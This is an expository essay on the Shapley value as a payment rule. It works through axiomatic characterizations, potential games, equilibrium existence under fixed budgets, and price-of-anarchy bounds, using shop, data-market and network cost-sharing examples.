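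These payments sum to 24. The rule is additive, and it doesn't depend on players' names if the payer uses the same detour for any first arrival who had a second option. A player whose choices never matter gets nothing. But B's pay now depends on how useful B would have been if A had made a window display, which A never did. The payer would need to know what each player could have done, and data companies' customers lack that information in the market that Feldman and colleagues study.

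A similar choice arises when a group's value depends on how the outsiders organize themselves. A player's marginal contribution then has several possible definitions, because a player who leaves may join any of the outside groups or stay alone. Skibski and colleagues prove that, for each definition in a broad family, exactly one rule satisfies Shapley's four conditions. But the conditions don't determine which definition the payer should use. In a payment rule, assuming that outsiders play null removes the need to choose.

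### The dispute over additivity

Efficiency, anonymity and the null-player property each concern a single game. Additivity links payments in different games, and the proof relies on it most. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, objected that the sum of two games has its own structure, so players may act or bargain differently in it than in the two games separately. Its worth to a player therefore need not equal the sum of the two games' worths.

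The *nucleolus*, another way of dividing value in coalition games, shows how much can depend on this. It compares what each group receives with what that group could earn by itself, and makes the smallest of these margins as large as possible. If several divisions tie, it compares the next-smallest margins, and so on. In the shop, the nucleolus gives A 18, B 12 and C 6. Each helper then gets 6 more than they would earn alone, and each pair gets at least 6 more than it would earn by itself. No division can raise the smallest margin above 6, because the margins of the three single helpers sum to 36 − 18 = 18.

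If the owner applied the nucleolus to each of the shop's dividends separately, it would split each one equally among the members of its group, giving totals of 20, 11 and 5. Applying it to the whole shop at once moves 2 from A to the other helpers. The nucleolus is efficient and anonymous and pays nothing to null players, so only additivity separates it from the Shapley rule here.

The objection is much weaker for a payment rule. Luce and Raiffa were concerned with what a game is worth to someone who has yet to play it. A payer divides money after the players have acted, and additivity compares payments at the same profile. If a second job would lead A to work differently, the profile changes, and the payer divides the earnings from the new one. Additivity requires only that the helpers be paid the same whether the shop keeps one account for everything or separate accounts for the till and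 the online orders. If the rule weren't additive, the helpers would have reason to argue about the accounts.

*Advances in Value Theory* gives another interpretation of additivity, as a condition on gambles between two games. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the shop has a busy day or a quiet one. An additive rule must pay each player half as much when all earnings are halved, because two identical halves make up the whole. So if the owner sets payments before the toss, based on average earnings, each player gets the same on average as if the owner had waited for the result. This interpretation assumes that players care only about their average pay, which isn't true of someone who strongly dislikes risk.

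Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that for any given game, the four conditions need to hold only for its subgames and the games we can make by adding and subtracting them. A subgame here is the same game with some players' contributions removed. This is enough because every dividend job is such a combination. The job for A and B is the shop with only those two available, minus the shop with only A available, minus the shop with only B available. It is worth 24 − 12 − 6 = 6 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The proof with dividends therefore never needs to compare the shop with an unrelated business.

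None of these replies proves that a payer must want additivity. A payer who caps each person's pay at 15 gives it up, since someone who earns 10 on each of two jobs would get 15 instead of 20 when the jobs are combined. But some link between games is necessary. Without one, an owner could use the Shapley rule when the helpers add less than 1,000 and the nucleolus when they add more. This hybrid is efficient and anonymous and pays null players nothing, but an extra penny of earnings could abruptly change everyone's pay.

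### Two proofs without additivity

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the null-player property with *strong monotonicity*, which requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's payment is at least as large too. For example, if C learns to work faster and adds more to every group, C's pay must not fall. Young proved that the Shapley rule is the only efficient and anonymous rule with this property.

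A player with the same marginal contributions in two games therefore gets the same payment in both, because neither payment can be lower than the other. The proof needs only this fact, which leads to A's payment in the shop in a few steps.

B's own dividend of 6 has no effect on A's marginal contributions, so we can delete it without changing A's pay. The remaining dividends are 12 for A alone, 6 for the pair A and B, 6 for the pair A and C, and 6 for all three players, which total 30. In this smaller game, B's marginal contributions depend only on the dividend for the pair A and B and the dividend for all three. B therefore gets the same pay as in a game with just those two dividends, which total 12.

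In that game, C's contributions depend only on the dividend of the full group. If this were the only dividend, the three helpers would be interchangeable and would get 2 each, so C gets 2. A and B are interchangeable in the game worth 12, so they get 5 each from the remaining 10. In the game worth 30, B also gets 5, and so does C, who is interchangeable with B there. That leaves 20 for A.

The same method works for any game. Whenever a player is missing from some group with a dividend, we delete that dividend and find the player's payment in the simpler game that remains. Players who belong to every group with a dividend are interchangeable, so they split what is left equally. Young's own proof is slightly longer because he considers only games in which separate groups never lose by combining, so every game in his argument must be of that kind. His theorem therefore also applies to payers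 who face only such games.

Young points out that his condition is much weaker than the two it replaces, additivity and the null-player property. If a player has the same marginal contributions in two games, the player is null in the difference between them, so those two properties together imply equal payments in both games. The nucleolus fails even a weaker kind of monotonicity. Megiddo found an example in which the total to be divided rises and the value of every smaller group stays the same, but one player's nucleolus payment falls. A team leader using the nucleolus could therefore end up cutting someone's pay because the team's overall result improved.

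#### Balanced contributions

In 1980 Roger Myerson characterized the Shapley value by what players lose when others leave. A rule has *balanced contributions* if, for any two players, each would lose the same amount if the other left. In the shop, C's payment falls from 5 to 0 if A leaves. If C leaves, A's payment falls from 20 to 15, also a loss of 5. A and B would each lose 5 if the other left, and B and C would each lose 2.

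Under the Shapley rule the losses match because when a player leaves, the dividends of every group that included them disappear. A and C share two dividends, the 6 of their pair and the 6 of the full group. Each receives 3 from the first and 2 from the second, so each loses 5 if the other leaves.

Efficiency and balanced contributions are enough to calculate all the payments, starting from the smallest groups. A helper working alone gets whatever they add. When A and B work together, balanced contributions requires that A's pay minus 12 equals B's pay minus 6. Since together they add 24, A gets 15 and B gets 9. In the same way, A and C get 15 and 3, and B and C get 6 and 0. With all three, A's pay exceeds B's by 15 − 6 = 9 and C's by 15 − 0 = 15. The payments must sum to 36, so they are 20, 11 and 5.

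This route suits payment rules because it can stay within one game with one value function, which avoids the objection to adding games together. A player leaves by playing null, so the payer only compares payments at different profiles of the same game. The payment rule must meet three conditions: players who play null get nothing, the payments sum to the value created, and, for any two active players, each would lose the same amount if the other switched to null. Repeating the argument above for larger and larger sets of active players shows that only the Shapley rule meets all three.

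Balanced contributions may still seem less obviously fair than the null-player property. A and C each lose the same amount of money if the other leaves, but that amount is all of C's pay and only a quarter of A's. The condition also concerns payments for groups that may never work together. Skibski and colleagues mention another characterization, by Hart and Mas-Colell, which uses a potential function.

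### Giving up one condition

None of Shapley's four conditions follows from the other three. For each condition there is a rule that fails it and meets the rest:

| Condition given up | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 19.50 | 10.50 | 4.50 |
| Anonymity | Weighted Shapley value, with double weight for C | 18.50 | 10.50 | 7 |
| Null-player property | Equal split | 12 | 12 | 12 |
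| Additivity | Nucleolus | 18 | 12 | 6 |

If the owner gives up the null-player property, any fixed mixture of an equal split and the Shapley rule is also possible, because it is still efficient, anonymous and additive. With half of each, A gets 16, B gets 11.50 and C gets 8.50. An owner might choose such a mixture to keep the lowest payment from being very small. However, the mixture pays B less when C is present but adds nothing. If A stays out and the owner splits the equal half between B and C, then B gets 4.50 and C gets 1.50, although B alone would have brought in all 6.

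The mixture also fails strong monotonicity. If A repairs the owner's garage for an extra 10, A's pay goes up by only about 6.67, and B and C get about 1.67 more each. An owner who uses the mixture in effect taxes each person's contribution at 50% and divides the proceeds equally. Giving equal division less weight in the mixture lowers the tax.

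## Does the resulting game settle into an equilibrium?

When players know how they will be paid, each player's best action often depends on what the others do. In a *pure Nash equilibrium*, each player makes a definite choice and none gains by changing it alone. If a game has no such equilibrium, at least one player would gain by switching, whatever the players choose. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. Fewer games have a pure equilibrium, but a game that pays players by the Shapley rule always does.

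### Two data companies and one advertising slot

In the advertising market that Feldman and colleagues studied, a website auctions a slot each time someone visits. Everyone knows how common each type of visitor is and how much each advertiser would pay to reach it. Neither the website nor the advertisers know which type has just arrived, but each data company can sort the types into groups and tell which group the visitor belongs to. Its strategy is how much detail to report. It may merge some of its groups, and merging them all means staying silent. A company that could tell four types apart would have 15 strategies.

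The reports go straight to the advertisers, because the auction runs too fast for the website to collect the reports and publish only the useful ones. Each advertiser then bids the average value of the types that are still possible, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the reports together divide the types into sets $S$, the website's average revenue is

$$R=\sum_S \mu(S)\,b(S),$$

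where $\mu(S)$ is the probability that the visitor belongs to $S$ and $b(S)$ is the second-highest bid in that case. This revenue is the value function of the game.

In the earlier example with a gender company and a location company, revenue was \$25 if both stayed silent, \$50 if one spoke and nothing if both did. These figures assume four equally common types of visitor and four advertisers, each of whom would pay \$100 for a different type and nothing for the others. With no information, each bids \$25. If they learn only that the visitor is a woman, two of them have an even chance of getting the visitor they want, and each bids \$50. If they also learn her location, one bids \$100 and the rest bid nothing.

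The Shapley payments, with the gender company's first, are:

| | Location company silent | Location company speaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Gender company silent** | 0, 0 | 0, 25 |
| **Gender company speaks** | 25, 0 | −12.50, −12.50 |

The pure equilibria are the two profiles in which exactly one company speaks. The speaker would lose 25 by falling silent, and the silent company would lose 12.50 by speaking. The payment rule does not determine which company speaks.

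There is also an equilibrium in which each company speaks with probability 2/3 and earns nothing on average whatever it does. The website's average revenue is then \$25, the same as with no companies.

### Why a pure equilibrium always exists

Suppose player $i$ switches strategy and the profile changes from $a$ to $a'$. As with A's move from the till to the window, only the groups that include $i$ affect the change in $i$'s payment. Writing $J$ for these groups, we get

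$$\Pi_i(a')-\Pi_i(a)=\sum_{J\ni i}\frac{(|J|-1)!\,(n-|J|)!}{n!}\left[v(a'_J)-v(a_J)\right].$$

The weight in front of the bracket depends on the size of the group and not on which member is switching. A single function can therefore keep track of everyone's incentives:

$$\Phi(a)=\sum_{J\neq\emptyset}\frac{(|J|-1)!\,(n-|J|)!}{n!}\,v(a_J).$$

When $i$ switches, the terms for groups without $i$ stay the same, and the other terms change by the amount in the first formula. So $\Phi(a')-\Phi(a)=\Pi_i(a')-\Pi_i(a)$ for every player and every switch, which makes $\Phi$ a potential function and the game a *potential game*. Two intermediate lines in the printed proof by Feldman and colleagues have the subtraction in the wrong order, but the conclusion is correct.

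With two companies, each one-company group has weight 1/2 and so does the pair. The potential is

- 25/2 + 25/2 + 25/2 = 37.50 when both are silent,
- 50/2 + 25/2 + 50/2 = 62.50 when one speaks,
- 50/2 + 50/2 + 0/2 = 50 when both speak.

The first company to speak raises the potential by 25, which is its payment. If the other company then speaks too, the potential falls by 12.50, which is what that company would lose.

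When players revise their strategies one at a time, switching only when it raises their own payment, each switch also raises the potential, so they can never return to a profile they have left. There are finitely many profiles, so the switching must stop. It can stop only at a profile where nobody gains by switching alone, which is a pure equilibrium. The players don't need to know the potential function, or even the value function, as long as each can tell which of their own strategies would pay more.

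The proof sets no useful limit on how long this takes. It guarantees only that play never visits the same strategy profile twice, and four companies with 15 strategies each have 50,625 profiles. The proof also depends on players moving one at a time. If both companies start out silent and respond at the same time, they both speak. Each then finds that it would have earned more by staying silent, so both fall silent, and the cycle can repeat forever.

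The potential also differs from the value. When both companies speak, the potential is higher than when both are silent, but revenue is \$0 instead of \$25. Players whose moves raise the potential may therefore end up at a profile that does not have the highest value.

#### Adding the cost of effort

Players usually care about more than their payment. Suppose helping in the shop has an effort cost of 10 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C. If each player's cost depends only on that player's own strategy, we can subtract everyone's costs from the potential, and the proof still works.

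If only A helps, A earns 12 and comes out 2 ahead. B would earn 9 by joining and C would earn 3, less than their costs, so both stay out, and this is an equilibrium. If all three help, they earn 20, 11 and 5, which covers each person's cost, so this is also an equilibrium. The shop's added earnings are 12 in the first case and 36 in the second. The rule guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that the helpers will reach the better one.

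### Hart and Mas-Colell's potential

The potential of the payment game is closely related to a function that Hart and Mas-Colell (1989) defined for coalition games in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*. The function assigns each game a single number, $P$, such that the players' marginal contributions to $P$ add up to the value of the full group. A player's marginal contribution to $P$ is the amount by which $P$ would fall if that player left. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that exactly one function has this property, and that the players' marginal contributions to it are their Shapley values.

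The shop's table of added earnings shows why there is only one. A game with no players has $P=0$. With one helper, $P$ must equal what that helper adds, so it is 12 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. With A and B together, their contributions to $P$ are $P-6$ and $P-12$. These must sum to 24, so $P$ is 21. In the same way it is 15 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. For all three helpers the condition is

$$(P-6)+(P-15)+(P-21)=36,$$

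so $P=26$. Removing A leaves 6, so A gets 20. Removing B leaves 15 and removing C leaves 21, which gives B 11 and C 5. Each step has only one solution, and the same is true in a game of any size.

Nobody receives the potential of 26. According to *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value, and games with externalities*, it is the expected total worth when the players split into groups at random. In the shop, let A start a group. B joins A or starts a separate group, with equal probability. C then joins A's group, joins B's group (which may be the same one), or starts a new group, with probability 1/3 each. All three helpers end up together with probability 1/3 and earn 36. The other four arrangements each have probability 1/6 and earn 18, 24, 24 and 18. The expected total is 36/3 + (18 + 24 + 24 + 18)/6 = 12 + 14 = 26.

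The payment game's potential at a profile $a$ is Hart and Mas-Colell's potential for the coalition game that $a$ generates, plus a constant. The constant is $v(\varnothing)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)$, which comes from counting the baseline in every group. For the two data companies, the constant is 37.50, so the payment game's potentials of 37.50, 62.50 and 50 correspond to Hart and Mas-Colell potentials of 0, 25 and 12.50. Since the constant is the same at every profile, it doesn't affect anyone's incentives.

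### Every potential game has Shapley payoffs

Conversely, by Ui's theorem, the payoffs of any potential game are the Shapley values of a family of coalition games, one for each strategy profile, in which a group's worth depends only on the strategies of its own members. Without this restriction the theorem would be trivial, because we could let each group be worth the sum of its members' payoffs.

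The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Switching to defection raises a player's payoff by 2 if the other cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. A potential function is therefore 0 when nobody defects, 2 when one player does and 3 when both do.

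Suppose a cooperator is worth −3 alone, a defector is worth 2 alone, and the pair is worth the sum of their payoffs. Each player gets what they are worth alone plus half the difference between the pair's worth and the sum of their worths alone. If both cooperate, the pair is worth 6, which is 12 more than −3 − 3, so each gets −3 + 6 = 3. If one defects, the pair is worth 5, which is 6 more than 2 − 3, so the defector gets 2 + 3 = 5 and the cooperator gets −3 + 3 = 0. If both defect, the pair is worth 2, which is 2 less than 2 + 2, so each gets 2 − 1 = 1.

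This works in general because a player's payoff in a potential game is the potential plus a part that depends only on what the others do:

$$u_i(a)=\Phi(a)+Q_i(a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ lists the strategies of everyone except $i$. With two or more players, we can give the full group a dividend of $n\left(\Phi(a)+\sum_j Q_j(a_{-j})\right)$. For each player $j$, the group of everybody but $j$ gets a dividend of $-(n-1)\,Q_j(a_{-j})$, and all other dividends are zero. Splitting each dividend equally gives player $i$ the amount $\Phi+\sum_j Q_j-\sum_{j\ne i}Q_j=\Phi+Q_i$, which is the right payoff.

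An equilibrium also need not be good for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, although both would be better off cooperating.

### Which other rules guarantee an equilibrium?

Many games that have pure equilibria are not potential games, so a quite different payment rule might still guarantee an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues examined this possibility for games in which players choose which resources to use, such as roads or network links. Each resource has a table giving the total welfare for every set of users, and a rule for dividing that total among them. A player's payoff is the sum of their shares from the resources they use.

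An equal split can leave the game without an equilibrium. Suppose there are two shops, each with the earnings table from before. A is away, and B and C each choose where to work. An equal split pays them 3 each when they work together, while alone B gets 6 and C gets nothing. C therefore always wants to join B, and B always wants to get away, so none of the four combinations is an equilibrium. Under the Shapley rule, B gets 6 and C gets 0 in either shop, so neither has a reason to move.

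Chen and co-authors, and later Marden and Wierman, found a welfare table for which only Shapley-type rules can guarantee an equilibrium while paying out the exact total. In that table every non-empty group has the same cost, like a road that costs the same to build however many people use it. This left open whether another rule could work for a payer who knows they have a different table. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that, for any fixed set of tables, a rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game built from them only if it is a Shapley value, possibly with weights for the players and ranks that put some before others. If the payments must also add up to the welfare in the table, that Shapley value must be computed from the same table.

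The proof eliminates the other rules with a series of small games that have no equilibrium. Most of these games resemble the one with the two shops, where one player chases another who is trying to escape. They establish the following:

- A player who contributes nothing to a group gets nothing, and the others get what they would get without that player. The equal split violates this condition.
- The rule must divide each dividend separately among the members of its group, and no member's share of it may be negative.
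- Two players must split every dividend they share in the same ratio. If A and B split their own dividend equally, B cannot get twice as much as A from the dividend of all three helpers.
- The ratios must also agree around a circle. Suppose A and B share equally, B gets twice as much as C, and C gets twice as much as A. Then B's share should be four times A's as well as equal to it.

Any payment rule that satisfies all of these conditions comes from a single set of weights and ranks. With weights, a player's payment changes in proportion to the change in the potential, so players who improve their payments one at a time must still eventually stop. Rules with ranks need a slightly more complicated potential, but they also guarantee an equilibrium.

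The last-in rule also guarantees an equilibrium, because when one player switches, that player's last-in payment changes by exactly as much as the total value, so the value function itself is a potential. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a rule to be the Shapley value of a different table, one that lists the total the rule pays out to each group. In the shop, the last-in payments total 12 for A alone, 6 for B alone, 30 for A and B, 24 for A and C, 6 for B and C, and 60 for all three. The Shapley payments for this table are 30, 18 and 12 to A, B and C, which are the last-in payments in the original shop. Every dividend in the new table is the old one multiplied by the number of people in the group, so each member's equal share is the whole of the original dividend.

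The theorem covers rules that must work for every list of resources and every set of options that players might have. Other rules may work when the payer knows that the options are limited. For example, Marden and Wierman found another rule that pays out the exact total and guarantees an equilibrium in certain coverage games, where each player can choose only one resource. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues leave open which limits on the players' options would make other rules work.

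### A fixed budget can remove the equilibrium

A platform that pays people for videos or music may have a fixed sum to distribute, however much value they create. *Compensation Design* analyses this case. Creators decide whether to take part, and each has a private cost that the payment rule cannot depend on. If the group $S$ takes part, the platform divides its budget $B$ in proportion to the Shapley values:

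$$p_i(S)=B\,\frac{\varphi_i(S)}{v(S)},$$

where $\varphi_i(S)$ is creator $i$'s Shapley value when only the members of $S$ are available.

Here the payer hands out a fraction $B/v(S)$ of the value created. Unlike the fixed fraction that Feldman and colleagues allow, this one falls whenever the group becomes more valuable, so a new creator can reduce the payment of someone whose own contribution hasn't changed. The change in a player's payment also no longer matches the change in any function that all the players share.

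*Compensation Design* uses an example with four creators to prove that such a game may have no pure equilibrium. Scaled to convenient numbers, creators 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 20, 17, 48 and 41 on their own. Some of their work overlaps, which reduces a group's value by 2 if it contains creators 1 and 2, by 5 for 2 and 3, by 10 for 2 and 4, and by 31 for 3 and 4. A creator's Shapley value is their value on their own minus half of each overlap with others in the group. An extra creator never lowers the group's value, and adds less the more creators are already in it. The budget is 60, and taking part costs the creators 15, 10, 12 and 20.

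Starting with creators 1 and 3, the game goes round in a circle:

| Taking part | Value | Pay to 1 | Pay to 2 | Pay to 3 | Pay to 4 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 68 | 17.65 | – | 42.35 | – | 2 joins for 10.38 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 78 | 14.62 | 10.38 | 35.00 | – | 1 leaves |
| 2, 3 | 60 | – | 14.50 | 45.50 | – | 4 joins for 20.50 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 60 | – | 9.50 | 30.00 | 20.50 | 2 leaves |
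| 3, 4 | 58 | – | – | 33.62 | 26.38 | 1 joins for 15.38 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 78 | 15.38 | – | 25.00 | 19.62 | 4 leaves |

Creator 4 then leaves because the budget stays at 60 when creator 1 arrives, while the total value rises from 58 to 78. Creator 1's work does not overlap with creator 4's, so creator 4's Shapley value stays at 25.50, but its payment drops from 26.38 to 19.62, just below the cost of 20. The group is back to creators 1 and 3.

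The remaining profiles are not equilibria either. If creator 3 is alone, creator 1 gains by joining. If all four take part, creator 1 gets 14.62 and gains by leaving. No group without creator 3 is an equilibrium, because creator 3 always gains by taking part: the payment is at least 60 × 30/78, or about 23, and the cost is 12. This covers all 16 possible groups.

The budget and the costs together prevent an equilibrium. If taking part cost nothing, all four creators would take part, since nobody's payment is ever negative. If the platform instead paid a fixed rate for each unit of Shapley value, the game would have an equilibrium even with the costs. At a rate of 60/78, the payments could never exceed the budget, because no group is worth more than 78. The game would then settle with creators 2 and 3 taking part, and they would get about 11.15 and 35. Creators 1 and 4 would not earn enough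 to join. The platform would spend only about 46 of its 60, so the fixed rate guarantees an equilibrium but not that the whole budget is spent.

The theorem of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gives some reason to expect that games with a fixed budget may lack an equilibrium. A rule that always pays out 60 can guarantee equilibria throughout their class of games only if it is a Shapley value, perhaps with weights, for a table in which every non-empty group is worth 60. The budget rule generally is not. Suppose three creators always add 1, 1 and 2, so that the budget rule pays them in proportion. If the rule were a weighted Shapley value for that table, its payments to pairs would determine the weights, and the third creator would get 8/15 of the budget in the full group instead of half. Some game with several such budgets therefore has no equilibrium. However, when there is a single budget and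 creators choose only between taking part and staying out, an equilibrium always exists if their contributions never overlap, so the four-creator example needed its own proof.

#### How serious is the cycle?

The non-existence result does not depend on large costs. *Compensation Design* gives a family of examples in which every cost can be as small a fraction of the budget as we like. But the gains from moving shrink even faster than the costs. In the version above, each step after the game returns to a three-person group gains the person who moves less than 1 out of 60. If the largest cost is 1% of a budget of \$1 million, so that creator 4 has a cost of \$10,000, some steps gain the person who moves only about \$6. A small cost of switching would be enough to stop the cycle there, though games outside this family might have cycles with larger gains.

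A platform can also replace the Shapley values in the formula with last-in contributions. Each participant then gets $B\,[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})]/v(S)$. When extra creators add less and less value, these payments never exceed the budget. Creator $i$ gains by joining $S$ exactly when

$$\left(1-\frac{c_i}{B}\right)v(S\cup\{i\})>v(S),$$

where $c_i$ is the creator's cost. The total value multiplied by $1-c_i/B$ for every participant therefore rises with each profitable move, as long as the value is positive and every cost is below the budget. This product is not an exact potential, because it doesn't change by the same amount as the player's payment, but it always moves in the same direction, which is enough to stop a cycle. In the four-creator example, the product is 40.80 for creators 1 and 3, more than for any other group, so they are an equilibrium. Creator 2 would now get only 7.69 by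 joining them and stays out.

Reaching such an equilibrium can still take a very long time. *Compensation Design* constructs games using the last-in version where the number of profitable moves before the players stop grows exponentially with the number of players. Finding an equilibrium by any method is as hard as solving a class of local search problems with no known fast general algorithm.

Where no pure equilibrium exists, creators may still learn from experience which choices earn them more. Suppose each uses a learning method that, over time, does at least as well on average as always taking part or always staying out would have done. Their choices then approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over groups from which no creator would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one choice. Every game of this kind has one, including the four-creator game.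 The group that takes part may keep changing from day to day, but the platform can still draw conclusions about its average value.

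## How much value is lost when players act in their own interest?

Under the Shapley rule, an equilibrium is never worse than having no players. A player can always play null and get nothing, so no player's payment is negative at an equilibrium. The payments sum to the value created, $v(a)-v(\varnothing)$, so $v(a)\ge v(\varnothing)$ at every equilibrium $a$. Feldman and colleagues use this to reassure website owners that data companies cannot reduce an auction's revenue at an equilibrium.

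If players choose at random, the same argument applies to averages. When the gender company and the location company each speak with probability 2/3, revenue is zero with probability 4/9, but average revenue still matches the baseline.

The argument fails if the payments don't add up to the total change in value. The last-in rule also pays nothing for playing null, but its equilibria can fall below the baseline. Suppose a shop earns 100 with no help, 80 with either of two clumsy helpers, and 90 with both, because the second repairs half the damage the first does. When both help, each gets 90 − 80 = 10, so neither wants to leave. The owner pays out 20 and keeps 70. Under the Shapley rule, each helper would owe the owner 5 and would gain by staying out.

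### Measuring the loss

Players can match the baseline and still produce far less than they could have. Game theorists measure this loss with two ratios. The *price of anarchy* is the best achievable value divided by the value at the worst equilibrium. The *price of stability* divides by the value at the best equilibrium instead, so it suits a payer who can propose an outcome and only needs the players to stick to it.

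When helping in the shop takes effort worth 10 from A, 10 from B and 4 from C, there are two equilibria under the Shapley rule. Either A helps alone and the shop earns 112, or all three help and it earns 136. The price of stability is 1, meaning the better equilibrium loses nothing, and the price of anarchy is 136/112, or about 1.21. If we count only the added earnings, the price of anarchy is 36/12 = 3. Feldman and colleagues count all revenue, including the baseline, which makes the ratios smaller.

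### When two reports cancel out

In the advertising market, even the best equilibrium can be much worse than the optimum. Feldman and colleagues prove that for every whole number $L$ there is a market with $3L+1$ types of visitor, $L+2$ advertisers and only two data companies in which the price of stability is at least $L$.

Here is their construction for $L=3$, using invented visitors of ten equally common types: three hobbyists (an angler, a chess player and a gardener), three kinds of student, three kinds of retiree, and a tourist. Each hobbyist has a specialist shop that would pay \$10 to reach that hobbyist and nothing for anyone else. A tour operator would pay \$10 for the tourist only. A supermarket would pay \$10 for any student, retiree or tourist, but only \$1 for a hobbyist.

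The first data company can recognize each hobbyist and each student, but can't tell retirees from the tourist. The second can recognize each hobbyist and each retiree, but can't tell students from the tourist.

The website earns the second-highest bid, so it needs two interested advertisers for each visitor. If both companies stay silent, the second-highest bid is \$1. If the first company instead pairs each hobbyist with one kind of student and reports only the pair, the supermarket bids \$5.50 for the angler's pair and the fishing shop bids \$5, so the website earns \$5. Each of the three pairs appears a fifth of the time and so adds \$1 to average revenue. The group of retirees and the tourist adds another \$1, which brings the total to \$4. The second company could also raise average revenue to \$4 on its own by pairing hobbyists with retirees.

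If both companies report their pairs, advertisers can combine the reports and identify every hobbyist exactly. The fishing shop then competes for the angler only with the supermarket, which bids \$1. Average revenue is 10 cents for each hobbyist and \$1 for the tourist, or \$1.30 in total.

Under the Shapley rule, both companies report anyway. A company that reports alone gets \$3. If the other company is already reporting, the second to report gets half of 4 − 1 plus half of 1.30 − 4, which is 15 cents. A company that stays silent gets nothing, so reporting pays more in either case.

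A company gains nothing by reporting less detail. Its payment rises with the sum of two revenues, the one its report would bring alone and the one both reports bring together. Isolating one more hobbyist adds \$1 to the first revenue. It takes at most \$1 from the second, and the supermarket's bid for that hobbyist adds back 10 cents, so the sum rises. This is true whatever the other company reports, so having companies choose their reports at random can't prevent the loss either.

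The best equilibrium therefore earns \$1.30 when \$4 was possible, a ratio of about 3.1. The value created is 30 cents instead of \$3, a ratio of 10. If the supermarket valued a hobbyist at one cent, revenue would be barely above \$1, and the ratio by value created would be 1,000.

#### The most that can be lost

With $k\ge2$ advertisers and $m$ types of visitor, total revenue in any equilibrium is at least the optimum divided by the smaller of $k-1$ and $m$. Feldman and colleagues prove this by showing that revenue is already at least that high when all advertisers stay silent. By the baseline guarantee, no equilibrium earns less than silence does.

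The best possible reports divide the visitors into groups. In each group, at least two advertisers are willing to pay the amount that the group adds to revenue. Those two would pay at least that much for a random visitor if there were no reports. So no group adds more than the revenue earned without reports, and since there are at most $m$ groups, the best reports earn at most $m$ times that revenue.

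To prove the limit of $k-1$, we set aside the advertiser with the highest bid under silence. In every group, at least one of the other $k-1$ advertisers is willing to pay what the group adds to the optimal revenue. These advertisers' bids under silence therefore sum to at least the optimal revenue, so one of them bids at least $1/(k-1)$ of it. The second-highest bid is at least that large.

The example has five advertisers, so the limit is 4, and its ratio approaches 4 as the supermarket's interest in hobbyists approaches zero. A website that could choose the companies' reports would do much better. When companies know certain types exactly and nothing about the rest, as they do here, a fast method from Feldman and colleagues always finds reports that earn at least a fifth of the optimum.

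### The last-in rule

Under the last-in rule, the best outcome is always an equilibrium. The value function is itself the potential, so no player can gain by deviating alone from a profile with the highest value. The price of stability is therefore 1, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note. In the market with the hobbyists, one company speaks and gets \$3, and the other stays silent because speaking would cost it \$2.70.

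In the shop, the last-in rule removes the equilibrium in which A helps alone, because B would get 12 for joining and values the effort at only 10. In the only equilibrium, all three help, but the owner has to pay 60 for added earnings of 36. The owner could instead pay 60% of each last-in contribution, so that the payments total 36 when everybody helps. The payments of 18, 10.80 and 7.20 would still cover each helper's effort. But A would get only 7.20 for helping alone, so nobody helping would also become an equilibrium.

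Neither the last-in rule nor the Shapley rule prevents bad equilibria. If a job worth 10 needs two people, neither person gains by starting it alone under either rule, so the job may never get done. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) compares worst equilibria when players share costs. In one of its cases, a rule designed to minimize the price of anarchy does 1.17 times better than the Shapley rule and 1.45 times better than the last-in rule. The last-in rule can thus do better than the Shapley rule at the best equilibrium but worse at the worst one. The paper also cites several results suggesting that the Shapley rule has the lowest price of anarchy among rules that pay out the exact total.

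### Sharing the cost of a network

When players share a cost, the ratios are the cost at an equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, studied users who each need a route through a network and split the cost of each link on it equally with the link's other users. The equal split is the Shapley rule here because a link costs the same however many people use it. The first user in any order adds the whole cost, and each user is equally likely to be first.

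Suppose three users need to connect to the same source. Users 1, 2 and 3 have private links that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The cheapest solution is for all three to share another link that costs 1.02, so each pays 0.34.

User 3 can save less than a penny by moving to the private link. The remaining two would then pay 0.51 each, so user 2 leaves for the link that costs 0.50. User 1 would now pay the full 1.02 alone and so moves to the link that costs 1, which is nearly three times the original share of 0.34. The three users pay 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, or about 1.83, in total, and this outcome is the only equilibrium.

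With $n$ users and private links costing 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to $1/n$, the shared link unravels in the same way, and the total cost rises to

$$H(n)=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n.$$

Anshelevich and colleagues prove that no network with equal splitting has a price of stability above $H(n)$. The potential of such a game is the sum of $c\,H(x)$ over the links in use, where $c$ is a link's cost and $x$ is its number of users. Since $H(x)$ lies between 1 and $H(n)$, the potential is at least the total cost and at most $H(n)$ times that cost.

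Suppose users start with the cheapest network and switch one at a time whenever they can save money. Each switch lowers the potential, so play ends at an equilibrium whose potential is at most $H(n)$ times the lowest cost. The equilibrium's cost is no higher than its potential, so the same bound applies to it. In the three-user example, the potential starts at 1.02 × 11/6 = 1.87 and ends at 1.83.

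$H(n)$ grows slowly, from about 2.9 for 10 users to 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. This makes the guarantee useful to an operator who can propose the cheapest network and let users adjust from there. Finding the best equilibrium directly is harder, because deciding whether a network has an equilibrium below a given cost is NP-hard.

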